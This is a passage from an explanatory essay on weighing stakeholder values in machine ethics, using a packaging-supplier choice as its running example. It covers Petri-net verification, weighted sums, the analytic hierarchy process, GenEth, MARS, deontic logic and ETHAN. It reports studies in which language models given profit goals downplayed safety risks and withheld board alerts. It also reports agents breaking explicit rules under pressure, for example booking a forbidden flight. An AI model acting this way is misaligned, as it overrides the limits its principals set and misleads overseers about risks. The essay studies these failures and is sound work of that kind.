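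The first check, verification, looks for faults in the structure of the rules. Dyoub and Lisi split their six rules into twelve simpler ones and drew them as a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move from a rule's conditions to its conclusion when the rule applies. A program can follow the markers to find rules that lead nowhere, contradict each other, form loops or repeat one another, and the robot's rules passed this check.

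They then validated the rules by comparing them with a reference model of what domain experts expect. This exposed two omissions that verification had missed. The robot did not account for the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine, and it lacked a rule that depended on them. Purchasing software could have the same fault. Its rules could be consistent yet never mention A's staff, and only somebody who knows that these people exist would notice the omission.

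After adding the missing parts, the researchers tested two cases against the experts' minimum of 0.7. For a patient whose illness was severe to degree 0.9 and whose mental condition was bad to degree 0.8, the degree of high risk was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passed. The other case should have led the robot to try again later, but it reached only 0.64 and failed. The researchers had also left out the certainty factor of the second rule in the chain, so by their own formula the result should be even lower. Both rules have a factor of 0.8, so the highest possible result is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. No patient could have met the experts' minimum through these two rules, so the factors or the minimum would have to change.

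This is one simple medical case, and only the risk module existed as a working program. The reference model is also no better than the judgement of the experts who wrote it. If a packaging company asked only its buyers to write the model, it would mostly learn whether the software agreed with them.

### An instruction to maximise profit

Companies increasingly let language models read the case file and assign the scores, and the choice of model matters. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) examined language models as judges of the payment risk of different kinds of merchant. The models differed substantially in how stable their scores were across repeated assessments. Anonymising the material reduced their biases but did not remove them. A company can at least run its scorer several times on the same inspection report and check how much the scores vary.

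A more troubling possibility is that the scorer's other instructions influence the scores. So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested this with eight language models, each of which played a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document, reported its findings, rated their severity and stated whether the board should hear of them. The three documents were ambiguous on purpose, and each contained a reassuring comment from an employee:

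- Workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters. The safety coordinator pointed out that the board's threshold was five.
- Seven of twelve near misses had happened on a shift that worked a fifth of the hours. The plant's safety manager credited that shift with a good reporting culture.
- A bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score lay on the boundary of a stricter hazard class. The regulatory manager was confident that the milder classification was correct.

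In a third of the trials, the models had no instruction about the company's goals. In another third, they were told that profitability was the primary objective, and were warned against both raising routine matters and missing material risks. In the remaining trials, the instruction also included the costs of both kinds of mistake. Each combination of model, document and instruction was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

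The plain profit instruction raised the share of risk-dismissing judgements by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The version that listed the costs on both sides had a somewhat smaller effect, raising dismissals by 5.4 points and cutting board recommendations to 66.0%. Severity ratings dropped too, although the documents were identical. Models rated a risk as "low" in only 0.3% of cases without a profit instruction, and more often with either version of the instruction.

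The models mentioned the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of runs, with or without the instruction. With the instruction, the share of runs that used financial arguments to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while the share that used them in favour of alerting the board fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the main result doesn't depend on it. When the judges scored the answers again without seeing the reasoning, dismissals still rose by 6.7 points.

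Because the documents were ambiguous, the experiment cannot show that the profit-minded assessments were wrong. As So also concedes, the severity field did not distinguish danger to people from damage to the business, so some models may have rated damage to the business. So therefore relies more on the board recommendations. These aren't a pure measure of danger either, since a profit-seeking company may also want to interrupt its board less often. The results do show that the assessment of a borderline safety report can depend on the goal in the instructions, and the report on B's factory could easily be borderline. When the danger was unmistakable, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model raised the alarm whatever its instructions.

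### Other objectives and other models

A further experiment with 3,240 trials on four models removed the warning about the two kinds of mistake and varied only the objective. It compared eight objectives with a baseline that had none. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the objective had no effect.

| Objective | Change in risk-dismissing judgements (points) | p-value |
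|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgement | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Stakeholder-aligned | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 | 0.062 |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

Two possible fixes, adding safety to the profit objective and telling the model to respect all stakeholders, gave estimates only about two points below the one for profit alone, and both just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. The safety objective made no measurable difference, which So takes as evidence that an objective's direction matters, not merely its presence. If direction matters, it is a little odd that the safety objective did not make the models more cautious than they were at the start.

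The effect also appeared in each of five other industries, averaging 12.0 points, though only the results for telecoms and merger advice were significant on their own.

The models differed widely. In the main experiment, the plain profit instruction raised dismissals by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini. DeepSeek-R1 shifted by 12 points, but only with the plain instruction. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 responded mainly to the version that listed costs. Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Because the eight models differed so much, their average is a poor guide to any one of them. In the most cautious of five statistical analyses, the main effect also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060).

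All eight models date from 2025, and their providers have since deprecated several of them. Newer models may be less susceptible. In a small follow-up with ten trials per condition, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it used high reasoning effort. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) gives a reason not to count on such a reduction. When GPT-4o was prompted to criticise its own plans before acting, its rule-keeping fell slightly more under pressure than it did without that prompt, and its justifications for breaking rules became more elaborate. The models in that study were also old, so a company has to test the model it uses.

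### Separating the scorer from the objective

Keeping the objective from the scorer is worthwhile even if its effect on the scores is small. B's saving already appears in the table as +4 for shareholders. If an instruction to save money also moves the workers' score from −3 to −2, the company counts the saving twice, and the second count could be mistaken for a fact about the factory.

In a separated design, the scorer receives the inspection report and the written descriptions of the levels, but no price, budget or company goal. The program stores the scores before another component, which holds the weights, compares the offers. That component should use ordinary arithmetic, since a second language model with a profit objective could generate reasons to disregard the scores. The scorer may still infer from the file that it is helping a buyer, and it will retain any biases from its training.

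No published study seems to have tested this remedy for harm scores. In So's experiments, the same model always assessed the risk and recommended what to do about it. The nearest evidence comes from Jiang and Tang, who gave agents rules that conflicted with their tasks. In one case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent searched the trains, found none that would arrive on time and booked a flight as an exception.

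The researchers then shielded the agent's planning component from urgent messages and failed attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average share of rules kept had fallen from 69.2% to 46.8% under pressure, but was 55.8% with shielding. For GPT-4o, it had fallen from 71.1% to 54.5%, and was 56.1% with shielding. Shielding therefore restored about two fifths of the loss for Gemini and a tenth for GPT-4o. These figures give only a rough idea of what separation might achieve, because the agents were planning tasks rather than scoring harms and still had access to the goal.

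A direct test would compare two groups of models. The first would assess the documents and recommend an action under a profit instruction, as before. In the second, a model without that instruction would score the severity, and a fixed rule would turn the score into a recommendation. The test would be cheap, since repeating the entire main experiment would cost about $123, according to So. A company could run the same comparison on its own inspection reports.

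## Setting the weights of competing values

A program can rank the packaging offers from their scores only after the company has given each of the four groups a weight. The weights sum to 1.

### The weighted sum

For each offer, the program multiplies every group's score by the group's weight and adds up the results:

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Here s stands for a group's score and w for its weight. Suppose the company gives shareholders a weight of 0.4, customers 0.3, workers 0.2 and the community 0.1. The totals are then:

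- A: 0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8
- B: 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.2
- C: 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.0

B wins, in spite of its dangerous factory.

The weights work as exchange rates. With 0.4 for shareholders and 0.2 for workers, one point gained by shareholders makes up for two points lost by workers. In a switch from C to B, shareholders gain two points and workers lose four, so these effects cancel out. B scores higher because customers gain one point, weighted at 0.3, while the community loses one, weighted at 0.1. With these weights, the large saving that a manager might cite in defence of B only offsets the danger to the workers, and slightly lower prices for customers put B ahead.

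### How small a change in the weights changes the winner

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs of a calculation to see when the result changes. Suppose the company moves weight t from shareholders to workers. A's total becomes 0.8 + 3t, B's becomes 1.2 − 7t and C's becomes 1.0 − t. B loses its lead quickly because it is the best offer for shareholders and the worst for workers.

| Weight moved (t) | Workers' weight | Winner |
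|---|---|---|
| Below 0.033 | Below 0.233 | B |
| 0.033 to 0.05 | 0.233 to 0.25 | C |
| Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | A |

Anyone who defends the choice of B therefore has to defend the exact weights. Ranking shareholders first, followed by customers, workers and the community, is not enough to justify B, because the groups have the same ranking at t = 0.06, where A wins. Giving the workers' weight as roughly 0.2 is not enough either. If the company rounds its weights to one decimal place, 0.2 could stand for anything between 0.15 and 0.25, and C wins at some of those values.

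The result also depends on which group gives up the weight. If the workers' extra weight comes from customers instead of shareholders, C overtakes B at 0.04 and A never wins, however much weight moves. A union that asks the company to count workers more should therefore also say who should count less. Equal weights are not neutral either, because they give A the highest score, at 1.25, compared with 0.75 for C and 0.25 for B.

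Errors in the scores can matter as much as the choice of weights. B leads C by 0.2, and one point on the workers' score changes the total by 0.2. If B's factory should have scored −4 instead of −3, the two offers would tie. A second inspection might therefore help more with the decision than a long discussion of the weights.

The company should report the thresholds along with the winning option. If it has a good reason to give workers a weight of 0.2 rather than 0.25, it can use that reason to defend B. If the weight was only a guess, the calculation hasn't settled the choice, even if the totals are reported to two decimal places.

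### Weights that management states

The simplest way to obtain weights is for management to state them. Anyone with access to the program can then read the weights, and people who object to them know who set them. The board can change them at its next meeting without retraining anything.

But few managers can explain why a group should count 0.3 instead of 0.25. If they see the totals first, they may also adjust the weights until the offer they already preferred wins. This would be easy, since the sensitivity analysis shows that a shift of 0.06 is enough to make A win instead of B. It is better to set the weights before any offers arrive and then test them on past contracts that most people in the company regard as clearly right or clearly wrong.

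### Deriving weights from pairwise comparisons

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare two things at a time. According to the textbook chapter *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025), decision-makers rate the relative importance of each pair of criteria on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 means both are equally important and 9 means one is overwhelmingly more important.

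To keep the example small, leave out the customers. Suppose a manager judges that shareholders are twice as important as workers, that workers are twice as important as the community, and that shareholders are eight times as important as the community. These judgements, with their reciprocals, fill a matrix:

| | Shareholders | Workers | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Workers | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
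| Community | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, scaled to sum to 1. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. With three groups, taking the cube root of the product of each row, then dividing each root by the sum of all three, gives the same weights. The cube roots are 2.52, 1 and 0.40, so the weights are about 0.64 for shareholders, 0.26 for workers and 0.10 for the community.

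The manager's judgements are slightly inconsistent. If shareholders count twice as much as workers, and workers twice as much as the community, then shareholders should count four times as much as the community, but the manager said eight. The consistency ratio measures this inconsistency. In a perfectly consistent matrix of this size, the largest eigenvalue (the factor by which the matrix stretches its principal eigenvector) is 3, and here it is 3.054. Halving the excess gives 0.027, and dividing that by 0.58, the average for random matrices of the same size, gives a ratio of about 0.046. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) gives the usual limit as 0.1, so the matrix passes.

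Yet the contradiction is large enough to change the winner. With the manager's weights and the scores for these three groups, B gets 1.71 and C gets 1.54. If the manager corrected the 8 to a 4, the weights would be 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and C would win by 1.43 to 1.29. The test is also very lenient here. After the two judgements of 2, any third judgement from 2 to 9 would pass, so the shareholders' weight could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.65. Passing the test also does not show that the weights are fair, since a manager who consistently treated workers as nearly worthless could achieve a perfect ratio of zero.

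The method is still useful, because many people find it easier to compare two groups than to divide a total weight of 1 among several, and the matrix reveals contradictions that a plain list of weights would hide. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly, from six for four groups to 45 for ten. *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026) recommends arranging the criteria in a hierarchy that reflects their dependencies, which can reduce the number. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) objects that the classical method assumes precise numbers, although people's judgements are often vague. A manager who says "twice as important" may mean anything from slightly more to three times as much. A sensitivity analysis covering the whole range would show whether the vagueness matters.

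### Rank reversal

The full method also compares the offers in pairs on each criterion and turns the judgements into shares that sum to 1. As a result, adding a new offer can reverse the order of the existing ones, which is a well-known objection to the method.

Suppose buyers compare two suppliers' offers, A and B, and give price and factory safety equal weight. They judge A three times as good as B on safety, and B four times as good as A on price. The shares for each criterion sum to 1, so A gets 0.75 for safety and 0.20 for price, an average of 0.475. B averages 0.525 and wins. Another supplier then submits an offer identical to B's. The shares are now split among three offers, so A gets 0.60 for safety and 0.11 for price, while B gets 0.20 and 0.44. A now wins with an average of 0.356 to B's 0.322, although neither offer has changed.

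Saaty replied that such reversals can be reasonable, because the number of similar options can affect how much people value each one. A painting may lose some of its appeal when copies turn up. This reply is not convincing for packaging, because a second dangerous factory doesn't make the first one better or worse. Defenders of the method also offer a variant that divides each option's score by the best score on that criterion instead of splitting shares. With that variant, B gets 0.667 and A gets 0.625 with or without the copy.

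A company can avoid the problem by using pairwise comparisons only to set the weights, and scoring each offer on a fixed scale, such as −5 to +5. Adding another offer then does not change the totals of the existing ones.

### Ross's duties and the first Anderson programs

A program can try to learn the weights from experts' verdicts on particular cases instead of asking anyone for them. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have applied this idea in several programs. They built on the work of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier one overrides it in a given case.

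Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, list Ross's seven duties:

- fidelity, which means keeping promises and agreements;
- reparation for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude, or returning favours;
- justice, which they describe as treating people as they deserve;
- beneficence, or doing the most good;
- nonmaleficence, or causing the least harm;
- self-improvement.

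Several of these duties apply to the packaging contract. Nonmaleficence counts against B, gratitude might count in favour of a current supplier that helped the company through a shortage, and fidelity covers whatever management has promised the shareholders. Ross gave no procedure for settling conflicts between duties except to use one's intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by declaring that the duty supporting it was the most important.

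Their earliest program, JEREMY, avoided conflicts by using a single principle, the greatest total pleasure. It rated each person's pleasure from −2 to +2, multiplied the rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 and added up the results, so everyone had the same weight. The researchers moved on because such a total can justify violating one person's rights to benefit others. Its successor, W.D., followed Ross's duties. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) report in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that W.D. used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules fitting all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

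MedEthEx applied this method to a single medical dilemma. A patient refuses treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program used three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scored how far each action satisfied or violated each duty, on a scale from −2 to +2, and the program used the differences between the two actions' scores. From four training cases, it learned a principle that covered all 18 possible cases. Under that principle, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit.

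The 2006 paper on MedEthEx describes logical rules and maintains that linear weights cannot express the relationships between the duties, although Dyoub and colleagues describe the system as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum. Two of the paper's training cases show why linear weights fail. In one, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right action is to accept the refusal. Compared with trying again to persuade the patient, accepting is 4 points worse for harm, 4 points worse for benefit and 3 points better for autonomy, so the weight of autonomy must be at least a third larger than the other two weights combined. In the other case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy in the false belief that the cancer is gone, and the right action is to try again. Trying again is 2 points better for harm, 2 points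 better for benefit and 2 points worse for autonomy, so the weight of autonomy must be smaller than the other two combined, and no positive weights can meet both conditions.

This result depends on the scale, however. If the ethicist had scored autonomy as +5 instead of +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal, weights in the ratio 2 : 2 : 3 would give the right answer in all four training cases. A company whose weighted sum keeps contradicting its considered judgements should check the scores before abandoning weights.

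### GenEth and its test against ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) generalised the method so that ethicists could use it for any dilemma. It represents each action as a list of integers that show how far the action satisfies or violates each duty. A case is the preferable action's list minus the other action's. GenEth learns a principle made up of clauses that each set minimum differences. One action counts as preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause.

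Suppose the packaging scores represent one duty towards each group, and ethicists agree that C is better than B. C's scores minus B's are −2 for shareholders, −1 for customers, +4 for workers and +1 for the community. The program stores these differences as a positive example, and the same differences with their signs reversed as a negative example. It starts with a rule that accepts every comparison, then raises the minimums until the rule rejects the negative example but still accepts the positive one.

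Two simple rules would do this. Under one, an offer is preferable as long as it is no more than 3 points worse for workers. Under the other, it is preferable as long as it is no worse for the community. A single verdict isn't enough to tell which group the ethicists had in mind. A and C tie under the workers' rule, because each counts as preferable to the other, but A beats C under the community rule. To settle this, the ethicists would have to judge more cases, ideally ones in which the two groups' interests conflict.

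Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%, agreed with the program. A majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from the training cases, where the program only had to reproduce verdicts it had already received. The test is decent evidence that outside ethicists accept the project's verdicts, but weaker evidence that the principles work in new situations.

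None of the questions concerned business. The 2006 paper predicted that business ethics would have its own duties, and that researchers would have to find a principle for them in the same way. Finding one requires cases on which experts agree, and they may not agree on whether to choose a cheap supplier or a local one.

The learned principle is easy to inspect, because the program can show which clause decided a case and the training cases behind it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that researchers later connected GenEth to simulated robots, which chose between six actions such as recharging, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. The paper also describes robots from the Bristol Robotics Lab that simulate the results of possible actions, score how close people and the robot itself come to danger, and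 combine the scores in a weighted sum.

### Learning numerical weights from people's choices

Developers can also derive numerical weights from experts' verdicts. *METHAD*, a program that advises on medical ethics, connects the features of a case in a network. Its developers set the weights of these connections with a genetic algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with random guesses, keeps the sets of weights whose recommendations come closest to those of human ethicists, and combines them into better ones.

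Other researchers have derived weights from the general public's choices. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers fitted priority weights to these choices and used them in a simulated kidney exchange. They advised against using the weights in a real exchange because the comparisons were too crude (they included only two ages, for example) and because patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff should all have a say.

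People also change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated some of the same kidney comparisons over several sessions and found that participants' answers were unstable. A program fitted to answers from a single day may therefore reflect the person's mood that day as well as their values. In the packaging example, moving 0.05 of the weight changes the winner, so even moderate instability could decide the contract. A company that learns weights from its buyers should ask them about the same cases again a few weeks later. It could then run the weighted sum with both sets of weights.

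### A system that takes the moral view as an input

In *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS*, Badea (2022) presents the Multi-valued Action Reasoning System (MARS), which leaves the choice of values and priorities to the user. The user enters the available actions, the values at stake, how each action affects each value, and a moral paradigm, which arranges the values in layers called strata. In the basic version, an action promotes a value (+1), demotes it (−1) or does not affect it (0). A difference in a higher stratum always outweighs any benefit in lower ones.

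In Badea's example, Hal is a diabetic who will die without insulin and could take some without permission from Carla, who is also diabetic. Taking it promotes Hal's life and demotes both Carla's life and her property rights. A selfish Hal, who puts his own life in the top stratum, takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives in the top stratum, where they cancel out. His choice then depends on property rights, in the stratum below, so he doesn't take the insulin.

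A company could put the workers in the top stratum and the other three groups in the one below. If MARS uses only the signs of the scores, it eliminates B, the only offer that harms workers. A and C tie in the top stratum, and they also tie in the lower one if the program adds up the signs without weighting them. If the lower stratum keeps the original weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, C wins by 0.4 to 0.

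Badea also allows finer scales, and using the full scores changes the result. A has +2 for workers and C has +1, so A wins in the top stratum and its higher price is not considered. Strata protect an important value from trade-offs, but with a fine scale they also give absolute priority to trivial differences in that value. A company that uses strata should therefore score the top one coarsely.

Badea reports that MARS can reproduce the results of earlier systems if the user picks a suitable way of evaluating the actions. This shows that MARS is flexible, but not which paradigm is right. MARS can also find the paradigms that lead to a desired outcome. This helps users understand a dilemma, but it would also help a buyer who had already made a choice and wanted a set of values to justify it.

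### When context changes the weight of a reason

A more fundamental objection applies to every fixed set of weights. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has argued that how much a consideration matters, and even whether it counts for or against an action, depends on the context. A long business relationship is normally a reason to stay with supplier A, but it counts against A if it has turned into a friendship that makes the buyer overlook A's high prices. A fixed weight for loyalty, whether 0.1 or any other number, would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

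GenEth handles part of the problem of weighing competing values. In one of its driving cases, a driver is far above the speed limit for no good reason, and the car should take control. In another, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. The learned principle favours an action that does more to keep the car within the speed limit, but only if it is no more than 1 point worse at preventing harm to people. The speed limit therefore stops counting in favour of taking control when a life may be at stake, whereas in a weighted sum it would always count.

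If two cases have identical scores but the experts judge them differently, the program also reports a contradiction, because its description of the cases is too simple. The experts then have to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or give an existing feature a wider range of scores. For the packaging supplier, they might replace "loyalty" with "reliable past service" and "personal favouritism", with a duty to maximise the first and minimise the second.

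Such a split is necessary because GenEth's clauses contain only minimums. Satisfying a duty better can never make an action less preferable, so a single feature cannot count for an action in one case and against it in another. A follower of Dancy would reply that new contexts will keep requiring new splits. That may be true of ethics as a whole, but a company that only buys packaging might need just a few. MARS instead lets the weights change with the situation, but somebody then has to provide weights for each situation and faces the original difficulty each time.

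### Weights for language-model agents

Language-model agents trade values off against each other even when nobody has set the weights. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) tested how language models choose between conflicting values in specific contexts. The models consistently chose safety over transparency and human autonomy, and generally chose privacy and fairness over performance, though WizardLM-2-8x22B sometimes chose performance over fairness. Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's Gemini Flash models often had no clear preference. Two agents with the same purchasing instructions could therefore rank offers differently because their developers had trained them differently.

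*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) infers language models' priorities from their behaviour, using a model from cognitive science that explains polite speech as a compromise between a speaker's competing goals. In open models, these priorities shifted sharply near the start of the later training stages. The choice of base model and its original training data had a more lasting influence than the feedback data or the alignment method. A company that fine-tunes a purchased model on some of its own examples may therefore leave many of the old priorities in place.

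Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, instead assigned each value a position in a model's internal activations and used the difference between two positions to predict which value would prevail in a conflict. For pairs of values not used in training the method, it scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on average across five models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing the activations also shifted the trade-offs in the intended direction for all eight pairs tested in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The method could one day reveal that an agent gives savings more weight than its instructions allow, but it is currently far too imprecise to distinguish a weight of 0.2 from one of 0.25.

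Another approach is to give the agent explicit weights. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes simulated agents that receive preference weights for values such as security, stewardship and pleasure. Agents with different weights behaved very differently in the same scenario. A company could give a purchasing agent weights in the same way, but it would still have to choose them.

A language model can also set the weights. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) contains a prompt that tells an agent to make the pairwise comparisons on Saaty's scale. Another prompt has a "captain" agent pick three to five criteria, weight them, score the alternatives and rank them. The result looks carefully considered, but if nobody reviews the comparisons, the weights reflect the model's training rather than a decision by the company. *Transforming User Defined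 Criteria into Explainable Indicators* derives the comparisons from a formula that measures how much statistical distributions differ. These weights are reproducible, but a statistical difference doesn't measure how much a worker's safety should count against a shareholder's saving.

A language model is more useful here as an assistant, drafting comparisons for managers to correct or flagging that 2, 2 and 8 are inconsistent. Once the managers have approved the weights, software can apply them with ordinary arithmetic. If the agent itself compares the offers, the company can test whether it follows the weights by varying t in small steps and checking whether the agent's choice changes near 0.033 and 0.05.

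## Prohibitions and company rules

In a weighted sum, a large enough profit can make up for almost any harm. With weights of 0.4 for shareholders and 0.2 for workers, even the gravest harm to workers, −5, lowers the total by only 1.0, and a gain of 2.5 points for shareholders offsets it. If an offer like B scored +5 for shareholders and −5 for workers, its total would be 1.2, which is higher than C's.

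Giving workers more weight makes harm to them count more against a decision but doesn't rule that harm out. A weight large enough to prevent every serious injury would also let a trivial difference in comfort decide between two safe factories. A prohibition rules out serious harm separately and leaves smaller differences to the weights.

### A floor of −2

The simplest prohibition based on scores is a floor. The program removes every offer that scores below −2 for any stakeholder, then calculates the weighted sum for the rest. B scores −3 for workers, so it is removed. A's lowest score is −1 and C's is 0, so both stay, and C wins by 1.0 to 0.8. The weights still matter, because moving more than 0.05 of weight from shareholders to workers would give A the contract.

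The ethical governor for autonomous weapons, an early program in machine ethics, worked in the same order. According to Dennis and Fisher, it first vetoed any attack that violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled, then looked for the weapon and release position that would cause the least collateral damage. Its case studies supplied the facts about the target in advance, and a floor likewise relies on someone having scored the offers correctly.

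The choice of zero point also matters more for a floor than for a weighted sum. If the present contract with A were the zero point, C would lie exactly on the floor for customers and the community, and one more point of harm to either group would exclude it.

### Two errors that let B through

Suppose the scorer underrates the danger at B's factory by one step. The workers' score is then −2, which is not below the floor, so B stays in. Its total also rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and it wins easily. Underrating like this is quite possible, because So found that a profit objective lowers severity ratings. A second scorer could check every offer within a point of the floor.

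B also passes if the program applies the floor to the workers' expected score of −1.8, which allows for doubt about the inspection report. It then ranks first with a total of 1.44. The floor rules B out only if the report is more than 75% likely to be right about the danger, which is when the expected score falls below −2.

If the floor applies to every possible outcome, it excludes B, because B could score −3. But almost any factory could turn out to be dangerous, so this rule would exclude almost every offer. The company therefore has to set a second limit, on probability. For example, it could exclude any offer with more than a 10% chance of scoring below −2. B would then pass only if the report was at least 90% likely to be wrong.

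### When every option breaches the floor

If A and C withdrew their offers, the floor would rule out the only offer left. The company could still award no contract, but that choice also affects people, so it needs its own row of scores. Suppose the company cannot ship its goods without packaging, so awarding no contract scores −3 for shareholders, −3 for customers and 0 for the other two groups. Then both remaining options breach the floor.

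The choice then depends on the fallback rule. If the program drops the floor and returns to the weighted sum, B wins by 1.2 to −2.1. B also wins if the program picks the option with the fewest groups below the floor. If the program compares the worst score under each option, the two options tie at −3. Someone should choose the fallback before such a case arises, or have the program pass the case to a person.

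Offer D should remain excluded even if no other offer is left. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026) describes the usual distinction in decision theory between hard constraints, which cover what one must or must not do, and soft constraints, which cover what one ought to do. The sanctions check is a hard constraint, while a floor with a fallback is a soft one. The company should disclose that the floor is soft if it advertises it as a guarantee to workers.

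### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Most company rules concern actions rather than scores. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that represents such rules, treats every action as either prohibited or permitted, and every permitted action as either obligatory or optional. In the packaging case, awarding the contract to D is prohibited, recording the reasons for the award might be obligatory, and inviting a fifth supplier to bid is optional.

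One of these terms is enough to define the others. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then:

- p is prohibited when O(not p) holds;
- p is permitted when O(not p) does not hold.

The logic represents what ought to happen separately from what does happen. If a buyer has signed with B against the rules, the program can store both the rule and the contract without contradiction and apply further rules to the violation. For example, a company that has bought from a dangerous factory might have to pay for repairs there. Philosophers call this requirement a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only after someone has violated another duty.

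Some rules also involve time, such as one requiring an inspection before the first order. *Formal Raising* (2026) reports that Priya and Rao combined deontic logic with a logic of time. They used automated theorem proving to evaluate the approach on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend.

### Rules with exceptions

A default rule holds unless an exception applies. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, can express this directly. A company that avoids unsafe factories but makes an exception for those that are improving could write:

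```
reject(X) :- unsafe(X), not improving(X).
unsafe(b).
```

The first line means "reject supplier X if its factory is unsafe and nothing shows that it is improving". The second means that B's factory is unsafe. A program called a solver derives from these lines that the company should reject B. Adding the fact `improving(b).` removes this conclusion, whereas in classical logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

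The word "not" here means only that the program cannot derive the statement. Without evidence of improvement, the program rejects B, the cautious result. But under the rule `accept(X) :- offer(X), not unsafe(X).`, a supplier with no inspection report would pass, because nothing shows that its factory is unsafe. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to decide, for each one, what should happen when information is missing.

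The solver looks for answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions that follow from the rules. A program may have several, such as one in which A gets the contract and another in which C does. It has none if one rule requires the company to award exactly one contract and the others reject every offer. The same problem arises when a floor excludes every option.

### Ranking the rules in ETHAN

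When two rules conflict, the program must have a way to choose which one to break. ETHAN, a system for controlling unmanned aircraft, ranks rules by how serious it is to break them. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assumed that the aircraft's ordinary plans were already acceptable, so the ranking matters only if no ordinary plan applies or the current one has failed. A separate planner then proposes new plans and labels each one with the rules it might break.

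In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. A higher rank means a more serious violation.

| Landing site | Ranks of the rules it might break |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | 4, 2 |

ETHAN compares the most serious violations first, which eliminates the field with people. The other two sites tie at rank 4, so it compares the next most serious violations and picks the road.

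This is strict priority, as with the strata in MARS, so no number of minor violations outweighs a major one. If the company ranked workers' safety above supplying its customers and making money, it would award no contract rather than buy from B, even if the danger at B's factory were slight, because ETHAN checks only whether a plan breaks a rule, not how badly. A company could avoid this by combining the two methods and counting a rule as broken only when the score is below the floor.

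The researchers analysed ETHAN with model checking, which explores every state a modelled system can reach. In their scenario, another aircraft is on a collision course and may appear or disappear at any moment. They proved that whenever ETHAN chose a plan that broke a rule, every untried plan broke some rule that was at least as serious. The proof required verifying four properties, each of which took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. How well the method scales to larger systems remained an open question.

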